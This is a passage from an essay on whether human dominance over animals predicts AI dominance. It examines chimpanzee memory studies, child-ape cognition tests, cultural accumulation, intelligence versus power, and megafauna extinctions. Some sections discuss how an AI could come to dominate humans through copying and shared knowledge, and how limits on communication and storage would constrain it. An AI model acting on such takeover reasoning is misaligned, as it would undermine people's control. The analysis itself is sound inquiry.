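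This does not refute the larger claim about evolution, since a species could have lost a capacity long ago for reasons that a game can no longer reveal. But that claim needs evidence of a loss, and the evidence is the gap between Ayumu and the students.

### The students had not practised

In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) accepted that the gap in the data was real but noted that Ayumu had gone through many sessions before the researchers measured his final performance, while the students had no practice. When Silberberg and Kearns had two people practice the same task, their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. In *Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?*, Cook and Wilson (2010) also trained two university students, who ended up substantially better than Ayumu.

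The chimpanzees had far more practice than the students. In the contest itself, each chimpanzee completed ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student completed one. The chimpanzees' earlier training matters more. At 50 trials a session, even the quickest of the newly trained chimpanzees had done more than 27,000 trials of finding numerals on a screen and touching them in order before the memory tests began.

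Cook and Wilson observe that Ayumu had practised extensively on the version without a time limit before he faced brief flashes. This practice could explain why his accuracy held up at short exposures from the first session, a result that defenders of the original claim can cite in its favour. In the untimed version, the chimpanzees waited a long time before the first touch and then made the others quickly, which suggests they had learned to memorise the whole display before starting. An animal with this habit would be well prepared when the display began to vanish after a fraction of a second, whereas a student used to reading numerals one at a time would have to find a new method within 50 trials.

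Ai's result shows that practice alone doesn't guarantee a high score. She had worked with numerals since the 1980s and still lost to the students, so Ayumu probably had some talent or youthful advantage that she lacked. But a difference between two chimpanzees doesn't show a difference between species. For that, a study would have to find that people still do worse after similar practice, and the four people who practised did not do worse.

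The evidence comes from only four trained people and one outstanding chimpanzee, Ayumu. Several of the people did as well as Ayumu on the five-numeral test, and even one would have been enough to refute, for that test, VOA's claim that his task was "impossible for a person to do". The results don't show how well an average person would do, because the volunteers may have been unusually able or patient.

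Inoue and Matsuzawa's statistical tests compared repeated sessions by one chimpanzee, Ayumu, with one session each by nine students. Ayumu did outperform those students, because a gap of 40 percentage points over that many trials is far too large to be luck. But testing him more often could not show how well other chimpanzees would do, and the only other one in the contest lost.

### More than five numerals

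The best remaining evidence for a chimpanzee advantage comes from longer sequences. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report that chimpanzees got 80 percent of trials right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. Their own human volunteers did well with five numerals but badly with nine.

With five numerals, 66 players came within 5 percent of Ayumu's score at the shortest exposure, but Roberts and Quillinan had included only players who got more than 75 percent of five-numeral trials right across all exposures. Their game was also easier than the original. The five numerals were always 1 to 5, so a player who had located four of them could work out the last, whereas Ayumu might see 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The average player was only slightly better than the Kyoto students.

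When players saw nine numerals for 210 milliseconds, they succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, about 3 percent. The best player at this level succeeded in 18 percent of 174 attempts.

Some drop in accuracy is inevitable because a longer sequence offers more chances to make a mistake. Five numerals require four real choices, since the last square is the only one left, and nine numerals require eight. If every choice were equally likely to be right, doubling the number of choices would square the success rate. A player who got 40 percent of the shorter sequences right would get 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the longer ones. The players' 3 percent is much lower, so each choice became harder with more numerals on the display. They chose the first numeral correctly about 80 percent of the time, which suggests that they could identify the numerals but soon lost track of their positions.

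Roberts and Quillinan conclude that people can do better than the 2007 experiment suggested but that chimpanzees can do better still. They may be right about eight or nine numerals. But half of their players completed 24 trials or fewer, and scores improved with practice. In their statistical model, every thousand earlier trials was associated with a rise of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals a player got right. Part of that rise may occur because people who are good at a game play it longer. Even so, the study compares Ayumu after years of training with visitors to a website, so the main objection to the original contest remains.

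Faster scanning might also account for some of the chimpanzees' success. Roberts and Quillinan describe eye-tracking research in which chimpanzees moved their gaze more often than people and rested it for less time on each spot, which makes them more efficient at scanning a screen. An animal that takes in more of a display before it disappears will score higher on a memory test even if its memory is no better.

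### What a fair contest would require

A fairer test would train both the students and the chimpanzees until their scores stop rising, then compare those scores. Giving both the same number of trials would favour the students, because they had been reading Arabic numerals since childhood, while the chimpanzees needed hundreds of sessions to learn the order of the numerals. The experiments with practised people come closer to this standard than the original did, but they are convincing only for five numerals.

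A fair contest would also match ages, for example by training children as well as adults. Motivation is harder to equalise, because a chimpanzee working for pieces of apple may care more or less about the next trial than a student does.

In a later Kyoto study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023), Muramatsu and Matsuzawa taught the same six chimpanzees to order numerals up to 19. The project ran from 2011 to 2014. On his best trial, Ayumu touched every numeral from 1 to 17 in the correct order. The chimpanzees also did some trials with the numerals masked, and in three conditions Ayumu did slightly better with them hidden than visible, scoring between 96 and 100 percent. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa attributed this to daily fluctuation in tasks he found easy. The six people in the study did only the version with visible numerals, so it provides no new comparison of human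 and chimpanzee memory.

The chimpanzees differed widely in how well they did the task. Across 24 versions, half of them with masking, Ayumu averaged 85 percent and the weakest of the mothers averaged 57. Researchers who tested only her would have formed a very different idea of what chimpanzees can do.

The study also hints at what the numerals meant to the animals. Four chimpanzees had to put runs of four consecutive numerals in order. They were right about 92 percent of the time both for runs within 1 to 9 and for runs within 11 to 19, but 81 percent of the time when the run included 10. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that the chimpanzees may have ignored the left-hand digit and read 11 to 19 as if it were 1 to 9, a shortcut that fails at 10. The chimpanzees could do the memory task by knowing the order of the symbols, without understanding quantity.

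Chimpanzees show respectable but not superhuman memory in tests that don't use numerals. One group of researchers hid food in containers and let 13 zoo chimpanzees search one container at a time, with a 15-second wait between choices. To avoid wasting a turn, a chimpanzee had to remember which containers it had already tried. *Chimps' working memory "similar to seven-year-old children"*, a BBC Science Focus article, reports that some remembered at least their last four choices and one young animal remembered more than seven. The researchers compared the animals with seven-year-olds.

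*On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) gives a lower estimate. Based on a review of experiments on ape thinking, it concludes that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with a traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for human adults. It places chimpanzees at about the level of a child of four or five. The figure of two is partly an inference, since Read first derived it from how wild chimpanzees crack nuts, and it is hard to reconcile with Ayumu's ability to reproduce the positions of nine numerals. Perhaps he stored the display as a single picture instead of nine separate items. If so, he was exceptionally good at one kind of remembering, and his scores would be weak evidence about his working memory in general.

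### A guessing game and a game show

Chimpanzees from the same institute also took part in a contest of strategy. In *Chimps 1, Humans 0*, Collins (2012) described a conference talk in which the economist Colin Camerer showed videos of Ayumu's memory test and then presented research on chimpanzees in Kyoto. Martin and colleagues, including Camerer and Matsuzawa, published such a study in 2014, titled *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*.

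Two chimpanzees each chose left or right on a touchscreen without seeing the other's choice. One, the matcher, earned food when the choices were the same, and the other, the mismatcher, earned food when they differed. Either player could exploit any habit it detected in the other. Game theory predicts an *equilibrium*, a pair of choice rates at which neither player could gain by changing its own rate.

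Suppose the matcher gets three pieces of apple for matching on the left but one for matching on the right, while the mismatcher gets two for any mismatch. If the mismatcher goes left with probability *q*, the matcher expects 3*q* pieces from choosing left and 1 − *q* from choosing right. The matcher can exploit the mismatcher unless these are equal, so at equilibrium *q* is one quarter. A change in the matcher's rewards should therefore change the mismatcher's behaviour, and in this case the mismatcher should mostly avoid the left.

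Martin and colleagues ran three versions of the game with different rewards. The chimpanzees' choice rates were extremely close to the predictions and shifted as expected when the rewards changed. The choice rates of two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Guinea, were further from the predictions. But the chimpanzees played only against each other, so they never beat a human. They were also practised at using touchscreens and did tests for food as part of their daily routine. The result is good evidence that chimpanzees can adjust to an opponent, but weaker evidence that they do it better than humans.

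Pigeons have done better than students at a puzzle about probability. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty, and the contestant may then stay or switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so staying wins one third of the time and switching wins two thirds. Most people think switching makes no difference, so they stay.

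In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) replaced the doors with three lit keys and the prize with grain. Their six pigeons switched on about 36 percent of trials on the first day and about 96 percent after a month. By the end of 200 trials of a similar game, students were switching only about two thirds of the time.

A player who switches on a share *s* of trials has a (1 + *s*)/3 chance of winning, so the trained pigeons would win about 65 percent of the time on average and the students about 55 percent. The students' switching rate looks like *probability matching*, a common human habit of choosing each option about as often as it wins, even though always choosing the better one would win more often.

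Practice was unequal here too, because the birds had a month of daily sessions. But the students had 200 trials with feedback and barely improved, so inexperience explains their result less well than it explains that of the students in Kyoto. Their real disadvantage was not being told the answer. A person who reads the explanation can switch every time from the first trial, while a pigeon can learn to do so only by trial and error.

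### The argument without Ayumu

An untrained person can clearly lose a narrow mental contest to an animal. But the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans has little support once people are allowed to practise. Russell's answer to Kelly doesn't depend on that claim, because humans also dominate species that surpass them in other ways, such as cheetahs in speed and eagles in eyesight.

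Other animals are better examples of superior memory than Ayumu. A Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later from memory.

People can use tools to make up for weaker memory, as they do for weaker bodies. Someone with a camera could photograph all nine numerals in far less than 210 milliseconds, then use the photo to touch them in order at their own pace. A forester with a map doesn't need a nutcracker's memory for places.

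The weakness of the Ayumu result matters when applying the argument to AI. If humans trail other animals mainly in strength, speed and the senses, and in mental abilities as narrow as finding buried seeds, then their success shows that a powerful mind can make up for a weak body. It is much weaker evidence that strength in some kinds of thinking can make up for serious weakness in others. An AI that can plan but cannot reliably remember or learn would have a weakness of that kind.

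## Children and apes on the same tests: the reply that humans win where it counts

Many critics care only about the human lead in the abilities that give a species control over others. They think sprinting, smelling and remembering scattered numerals have little to do with who controls a forest, so their view would stand even if Ayumu really could out-remember every student alive.

Judging this reply requires some idea of where humans outperform apes. Toddlers make a better comparison with apes than engineers do, since most of what an engineer can do came from teachers, books and colleagues.

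### Sixteen tasks for three species

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre. They wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human thinking. If humans simply have more general intelligence, because their brains are about three times the size of other great apes', children should lead by a similar amount on every kind of task. The *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, which the team favoured, holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these to acquire their other mental skills. If so, children at some early age, before any schooling, should match apes on physical problems and already be ahead on social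 ones.

The tests took each subject three to five hours, spread over several days. In most of them an experimenter sat across a table, hid a reward and let the subject choose where to look for it. The scores are percentages of correct responses.

| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where the rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
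| Object permanence | Track a reward moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a cup as the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a cup as it swaps places with others | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Infer from a rattle where the reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
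| Shape | Infer the same from a bump | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Fetch a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Pick the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's cues to find the reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show a person where the reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
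| Attentional state | Gesture in a way the person will notice | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The results matched what the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicted. Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, with children doing significantly better on four of the ten and chimpanzees on three. Children led on five of the six social tasks, and their social average was about twice that of either ape species.

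The averages depend heavily on two tasks, though. Each subject had only one try at fetching a reward with a stick, and most of the chimpanzees succeeded while most of the children failed. If we leave that task out and average the rest in the same way, children lead on physical problems by about 73 to 67. Much of the children's social lead comes from a single skill, copying a demonstrated solution, which was tested in just three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, their lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still clear.

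Guessing also narrows the gap in scores. In a task with two cups, a subject who knows nothing will be right half the time. If subjects either know the answer or guess, a score of 85 percent means knowing it on 70 percent of trials, and a score of 61 percent means knowing it on only 22 percent. So the children's lead on the rattling cups, which counts as a physical task, was bigger than it looks. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that children did well on the causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool. They suggest another interpretation, that humans may be special in how they grasp hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

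### Was it a fair comparison?

The tie on physical tasks is partly a product of the design. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills roughly match a chimpanzee's. Older children would presumably have beaten the apes on both physical and social tasks, so the tie doesn't show that humans in general are no better than apes at physical problems. Children at the matched age are already well ahead on social problems, which is hard to explain if humans just have more of every mental ability.

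Humans designed and gave the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier work with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or an ape. They also measured how readily each subject approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness was unrelated to social scores.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, are not satisfied. They count this study among nine that compared children from ordinary homes with apes from institutions, and they argue that all nine mixed up species with upbringing. A toddler has spent two years among people who point at things, while most of the apes had far less experience of this. The ages did not overlap either, since the apes were between 3 and 21. Parents mostly volunteered their children in response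 to advertisements, whereas researchers tested whichever apes were available. (One of their complaints, that apes had to deal with the tester through a barrier, has less force here because the children sat behind a window too.)

Small differences in procedure can produce a large gap between children and apes. In one experiment that Leavens and colleagues describe, about half of the one-year-old children pointed at a toy from where they were, but none of the ten apes gestured at food without first going up to it. The toys were less than 2 metres away, while the food was 6 metres away. When another team placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, roughly half the chimpanzees signalled from where they were. Leavens also re-examined an older study of pointing and found that the two apes that had grown up among people did about as well as the children.

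Two apes is a small sample, and following a pointing finger is much easier than copying a method. I don't expect upbringing to explain the whole difference between 86 percent and 10 percent, but we can't tell from this study how much it explains. If it explains a lot, part of the human lead comes from what a group gives its young, and a solitary human would lack it.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys scored about as well as the apes, despite their smaller brains. None of them used the stick successfully, but the macaques beat both ape species on the tasks labelled "theory of mind", meaning an understanding of what others see, want or know. Schmitt and colleagues don't conclude that macaques understand other minds better. An animal can follow a gaze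 by reflex, and the social tasks come mostly from research on human development, so they may be too hard to bring out differences among other primates. The battery is good for finding what toddlers can do and apes can't, but less good as a general scale of animal minds.

### A reply that cannot be false

Humans do lead, especially in copying, but this doesn't establish that copying gave them control. It is easy to make the reply circular by reasoning that copying and planning must be what counts because humans dominate and lead on those abilities, while trailing on smell. If elephants dominated, then by the same reasoning the trunk would be what counts. If "the abilities that matter" means "the abilities on which the dominant species led", no observation could count against the reply.

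It is also far too easy to find such an ability once we know which species dominates. If coin tosses decided which of two species led on each of ten dimensions, the species that came to dominate, for whatever reason, would have a 1 − (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 99.9 percent, of leading on at least one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same difficulty with the word "intelligence". In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admits that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence means power, the more intelligent side always wins by definition.

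One solution is to name the decisive dimensions before looking at who won. Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power does this for AI. Herrmann and colleagues also made their prediction in advance, but they predicted test scores, and everybody already knew which species was in control. A real test would check whether an ability such as social cognition predicts which of two nonhuman species controls the other. Some of the necessary scores exist, because researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

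A simple version of the reply, that better social skills bring dominance, looks weak so far. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, yet dogs show no sign of taking control of chimpanzees. Many other clever animals don't dominate other species either. A defender could answer that dogs are good at reading people but bad at passing on techniques. That may well be right, but it changes which ability is supposed to matter after the result is known, so the new version needs a new test.

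Another approach is to find people who lack the inherited know-how for the place they are in, and lost explorers come close. Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* describes Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. He and three companions left their base camp with five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They reached the northern coast after eight weeks, ran short of food on the way back and began to eat their pack animals. One man died after twelve weeks, and Burke and his companion Wills died later. Aboriginal people routinely lived in the same country because they knew how to catch the local fish and make the local seeds safe to eat.

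The Leakey Foundation's *Culture the engine of human adaptation* draws the same lesson from British explorers who starved. They were intelligent enough, but two years was too short to work out what the local people knew. *The cultural niche* claims more generally that no single person is clever enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any one habitat.

These cases count against the idea that a human brain is enough by itself. But they test survival rather than dominance over animals, and the explorers had language, guns and a lifetime of other knowledge. The cases also don't show that know-how would be enough without a human brain. The closest test of that is apes raised in human homes. Leavens and colleagues report that nearly all of them learn to point in answer to questions, but none has taken up farming or metalwork. Human dominance seems to have needed both the brain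 and the stock of knowledge.

### One clever individual or a group that remembers

A person alone on an island would keep any individual advantage in reasoning but lose most of the advantage that a group gets from storing and sharing knowledge. AI Impacts counts this group advantage among the objections to the argument from other species.

A small calculation shows how much copying could matter. If each generation invents *a* new techniques and the young learn a fraction *r* of everything their elders know, the stock of knowledge settles at *a*/(1 − *r*), where new inventions exactly replace what is lost. A species that passes on a tenth of its knowledge ends up with 1.1*a*. One that passes on nine tenths has 10*a*, and one that passes on 99 percent has 100*a*. Doubling the inventiveness of the first species would raise its stock only to 2.2*a*. So two species could end up with very different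 tools even if their individuals were almost equally clever.

The historical timing roughly fits this picture. Chapman remarks that humans long had no more power than chimpanzees, which is hard to reconcile with an advantage that lay in individual brains from the start. But another commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that early humans were so ordinary, since they already depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that each generation had to learn from the last.

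The two kinds of advantage imply different requirements for an AI to dominate humans. If individual reasoning made humans dominant, an AI would have to out-think people by roughly as much as people out-think apes. A single system could do that, and tests of its reasoning would give some warning.

If shared knowledge explains human dominance, a lone AI genius might be as helpless as Burke in the desert. It would need access to what others know, some way to keep what it learns, and partners to work with. An AI might get several of these easily. Commenters under the same post note that language models already take in far more text than anyone could read, and that copying an AI might take seconds or minutes, while training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years. An AI with fairly modest ability of its own could then do a great deal through its copies. In the formula, perfect copying means that *r*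 equals 1 and the stock of knowledge never stops growing. A system that cannot store what it learns is at the other end of the scale, unless notes or other systems store it.

One commenter finds the group account comforting, reasoning that a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and since humans already do, an AI could only do it faster. I don't find this very comforting, because the peoples Britain conquered accumulated knowledge too. Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries is Patel's own example. It had many inventors like Richard Trevithick, who built the high-pressure steam engine, and it could set up a global empire. Trevithick died in poverty, so the power went to his society rather than to him. Patel expects something similar from AI, with automated firms outcompeting everyone else through ordinary commerce rather than one machine outwitting humanity.

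If the systems' advantage comes from working as a group, people at least have more places to intervene. They can restrict which systems communicate with each other and what each one can store and access. These restrictions would do little against a system that didn't need partners.

### Einstein was not in charge

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, disputes the link between intelligence and dominance. In a Financial Times interview quoted by CoinGeek, he said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, and they were neither. He has also pointed out that politicians often have smarter staff but still make the decisions themselves.

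Part of this objection is about desire. LeCun repeated in February 2026 that humans want to dominate because they are social animals that crave prestige, and that machines will have this desire only if people build it in, according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). Even if he is right, this does not affect step 4 of the argument, which assumes nothing about what an AI would want. The part about ability is more damaging, because among humans, being cleverer than everyone else does not seem to bring control over them.

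The usual answer is that humans differ too little from one another for this to tell us anything. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line, with the last two almost on top of each other. Their brains have the same parts, and a chimpanzee could not tell which was which. He recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and thought Einstein belonged much further to the right.

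Hofstadter had a point, because Yudkowsky is measuring how similar brains are in design, while LeCun's objection is about what people can do with them. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that performance varies a lot. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from weak amateur to world champion level, which suggests that the range of human ability in chess is not narrow. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, yet some runners are several times faster than others. AI Impacts concedes that most of its AI examples are board games and that little can be inferred from human variation about how fast AI will improve. Still, the evidence makes "all humans are about equally smart" a poor answer to LeCun.

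A better version of the answer assumes only that the gap between species, or between people and an AI, is much larger than the gaps among people, not that people are nearly equal. Suppose power depends on skill plus everything else, such as money, allies and luck, and that everything else varies five times as much as skill from person to person. Someone whose skill exceeds a rival's by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, will come out ahead only about 56 percent of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions), which is consistent with physicists not running the world. With a lead of 20 standard deviations, the figure is about 99.8 percent. Intelligence can therefore be weakly linked to power among humans and still be very strongly linked to it across a wide enough gap.

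The numbers are invented, and "everything else as before" is a generous assumption. Einstein and the politicians of his day drew on the same stock of knowledge, lived under the same laws and could all find people to work with. An AI might have no money, no legal standing and nobody who trusts it. If those handicaps were equivalent to 20 standard deviations of skill, its chances would fall back to 50 percent. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. An AI would have to obtain that authority and trust from people, or find a way to do without them, before its lead in skill made much difference.

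## Mammoths, emus and mosquitoes: where human control holds and where it fails

The loss of most of the largest land mammals is the clearest sign of human power over other animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that lived in roughly the last 130,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two wild relatives of cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. The mammoths, the giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial all died out.

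Scholars have argued for over 200 years about whether hunters caused the extinctions, because the climate was changing too. If hunters were responsible, they did most of the killing with spears, traps and fire, thousands of years before guns existed.

### Hunters or climate

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared the two explanations worldwide. They listed 177 mammals of 10 kilograms or more that disappeared, either everywhere or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and calculated the share of large mammals lost in each of 229 countries and regions. If climate change caused the losses, the share should be highest where temperature and rainfall changed most between the last ice age and today. If people caused them, it should be highest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human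 species the animals met, and lowest in Africa, where large mammals had evolved alongside human ancestors.

The losses matched the history of human presence much more closely than they matched climate change. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78 percent. California lost 21 species, over half its total, although its climate changed relatively little. The history of human presence alone accounted for 64 percent of the variation between countries, while the best climate model accounted for 20 percent. Eurasia was the only region where bigger temperature changes went with bigger losses.

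The model behind the 64 percent figure does not measure hunting. It sorts the world into three zones by how long humans of any kind had lived there, so any other difference between Africa and the Americas would also count in favour of the human explanation.

The dates help fill that gap. According to Svenning and colleagues, the extinctions happened mainly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and came only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Where no earlier humans had lived, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Large mammals had also survived many earlier ice ages, some colder than the last. Relatives of the elephant lived in North America continuously for about 16 million years before they vanished. Mastodons, one group of those relatives, don't seem to have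 been starving at the end, since their tusks show that they matured at younger and younger ages over their last thousand years.

North America is nonetheless where the climate explanation has its best support. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, tested whether large animals declined there as human populations grew. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a stand-in for both human and animal populations. Because each date is uncertain, they generated many possible sequences of dates, fitted a statistical model to each and combined the results. They found no link between human and animal numbers from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but animal numbers fell as temperatures fell. This held for single species and for separate regions.

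Svenning and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that the climate was always changing, so in any short window some change will happen to line up with a decline. They add that spores of a dung fungus became scarce in eastern North America during a fairly mild spell, before the period's sharpest cold snap began.

Direct traces of hunting are patchy. South America has kill sites spread over about 10,000 years, which rules out a rapid extermination there. Australia has no kill sites. One cut bone from a cave in Western Australia once counted as evidence of butchery, but according to *Australia's First Peoples*, somebody probably cut it after it had dried out or fossilized. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré and colleagues, 2016) compared the extinction dates of Australia's giant animals with the climate record and ruled out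 climate as the cause. That leaves people as the main suspected cause, despite the lack of kill sites.

Specialists still disagree about what caused the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 mainly blamed humans, 82 mainly blamed climate and 71 blamed both, with most of the rest naming no main cause. Conclusions varied by field and by the area studied. In ecology journals, 36 percent of papers favoured humans and 17 percent favoured climate, while in ice-age science 31 percent favoured climate and 15 percent favoured humans. Most archaeology papers named no main cause. Global studies overwhelmingly blamed humans, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic leaned towards climate.

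A count of papers can't settle the matter, but that last pattern is informative. A study of one region covers one climate and one date of human arrival, so it can't separate their effects. The global comparison can, and it supports human causation as the better explanation for the losses as a whole, though confidence should be lower for any single continent. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, published in July 2026, still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

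### Why slow breeders lose

A few people with spears could wipe out animals that weighed several tonnes because large mammals breed slowly. If a herd would grow by 2 percent a year when left alone, but hunters kill 4 percent of it each year, it shrinks by 2 percent a year. After *n* years the fraction left is 0.98ⁿ, which reaches one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 years. A herd of a thousand would fall to about one animal after ten halvings, or some 340 years.

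Hunters can drive a mammoth herd into decline without being stronger than a mammoth. In this example, they take 40 animals from a herd of 1,000 in the first year, which is 20 more than the herd can replace. They don't have to intend the decline, and they might not even notice it, because someone who hunted for 20 years would see the herd shrink by only a third. The same hunting would barely affect a species that could grow by 30 percent a year. Hunters would have to kill nearly eight times as large a share of that species just to keep its numbers level.

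The calculation assumes that hunters keep taking 4 percent even when the animals have become hard to find. A predator that ate only mammoths would starve or move away first, giving the herd time to recover. People can live on deer, fish and roots and still kill any mammoth they meet, so their broad diet mattered as well as their spears.

Measurements broadly support the importance of breeding rates. *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size* reports that large mammals that produce few young run a higher risk of extinction than small ones, and that the same held in the ice-age extinctions. But *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* finds that species in Sahul, the landmass that Australia and New Guinea then formed, did not die out in the order breeding rates alone would predict, with the slowest breeders first. Inaccurate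 dates may partly explain the mismatch, because the last fossil found is almost never from the last animal that lived. Some species may also have been easier for people to find or catch than others.

The arithmetic also weakens the North American result. A constant number of hunters could still halve a herd every 34 years, and a comparison of the two populations would then show no tendency for animal numbers to fall as human numbers rose. Stewart and colleagues have good evidence against a rapidly growing human population quickly wiping out the animals it met, but much less against a small, stable population doing so gradually.

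Wiping out large animals also took the right equipment. According to *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, people lived beside South America's giant animals for about 2,500 years with little effect on them, and the decline began around 12,900 years ago, when a new kind of stone spear point spread. The earlier people were presumably just as clever. The same paper describes the survival of the guanaco as a puzzle, because this wild relative of the llama was probably the most heavily hunted animal of all.

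### The weight of people and their animals

Later changes are easier to measure. Biologists add up an animal group's *biomass*, the combined weight of its living members. Our World in Data estimates that the biomass of land mammals 100,000 years ago was about 120 million tonnes, almost all of it wild. By 10,000 years ago it had fallen to 90 million tonnes.

*The global biomass of wild mammals*, published in 2023 by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, puts the total weight of livestock at about 630 million tonnes, people at 390 million, wild sea mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at only about 20 million. Livestock therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about 30 to 1.

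In 2025 the same group extended the count back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives the results:

| Biomass in million tonnes | 1850 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals, land and sea | About 200 | About 60 |
| Of these, sea mammals | About 130 | About 40 |
| People and domesticated mammals | Far lower | About 1,100 |

Wild mammals now make up about 5 percent of the total weight of all mammals. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now. The total weight of marine mammals fell largely because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century, and the great whales have only partly recovered in the roughly 40 years since commercial hunting stopped.

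Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are rough. Critics of the 2023 census multiplied local densities by the size of each species' range and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that researchers tend to count animals where they are plentiful, and that the critics' method implies that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber Australians 20 to 1. Even if the critics were right, livestock would still outweigh those 158 species by more than 11 to 1.

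Weight alone is a poor measure of power, though. Cattle make up a large share of the 630 million tonnes because people want them, and their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. People choose where cattle live, which of them breed and when they die.

Land arthropods, such as insects and spiders, have about the same total biomass as all people and livestock combined, according to *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. Nearly all of these arthropods are still wild.

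### The Emu War

In 1932 some 20,000 emus, flightless birds as tall as a man, moved into wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia. Many of the farmers were First World War veterans who had taken up poor land under a government scheme, and wheat prices had collapsed. The farmers asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, for machine guns. He sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. Newspapers followed the campaign closely, and the historian Murray Johnson reconstructed it in *Feathered Foes* (2006).

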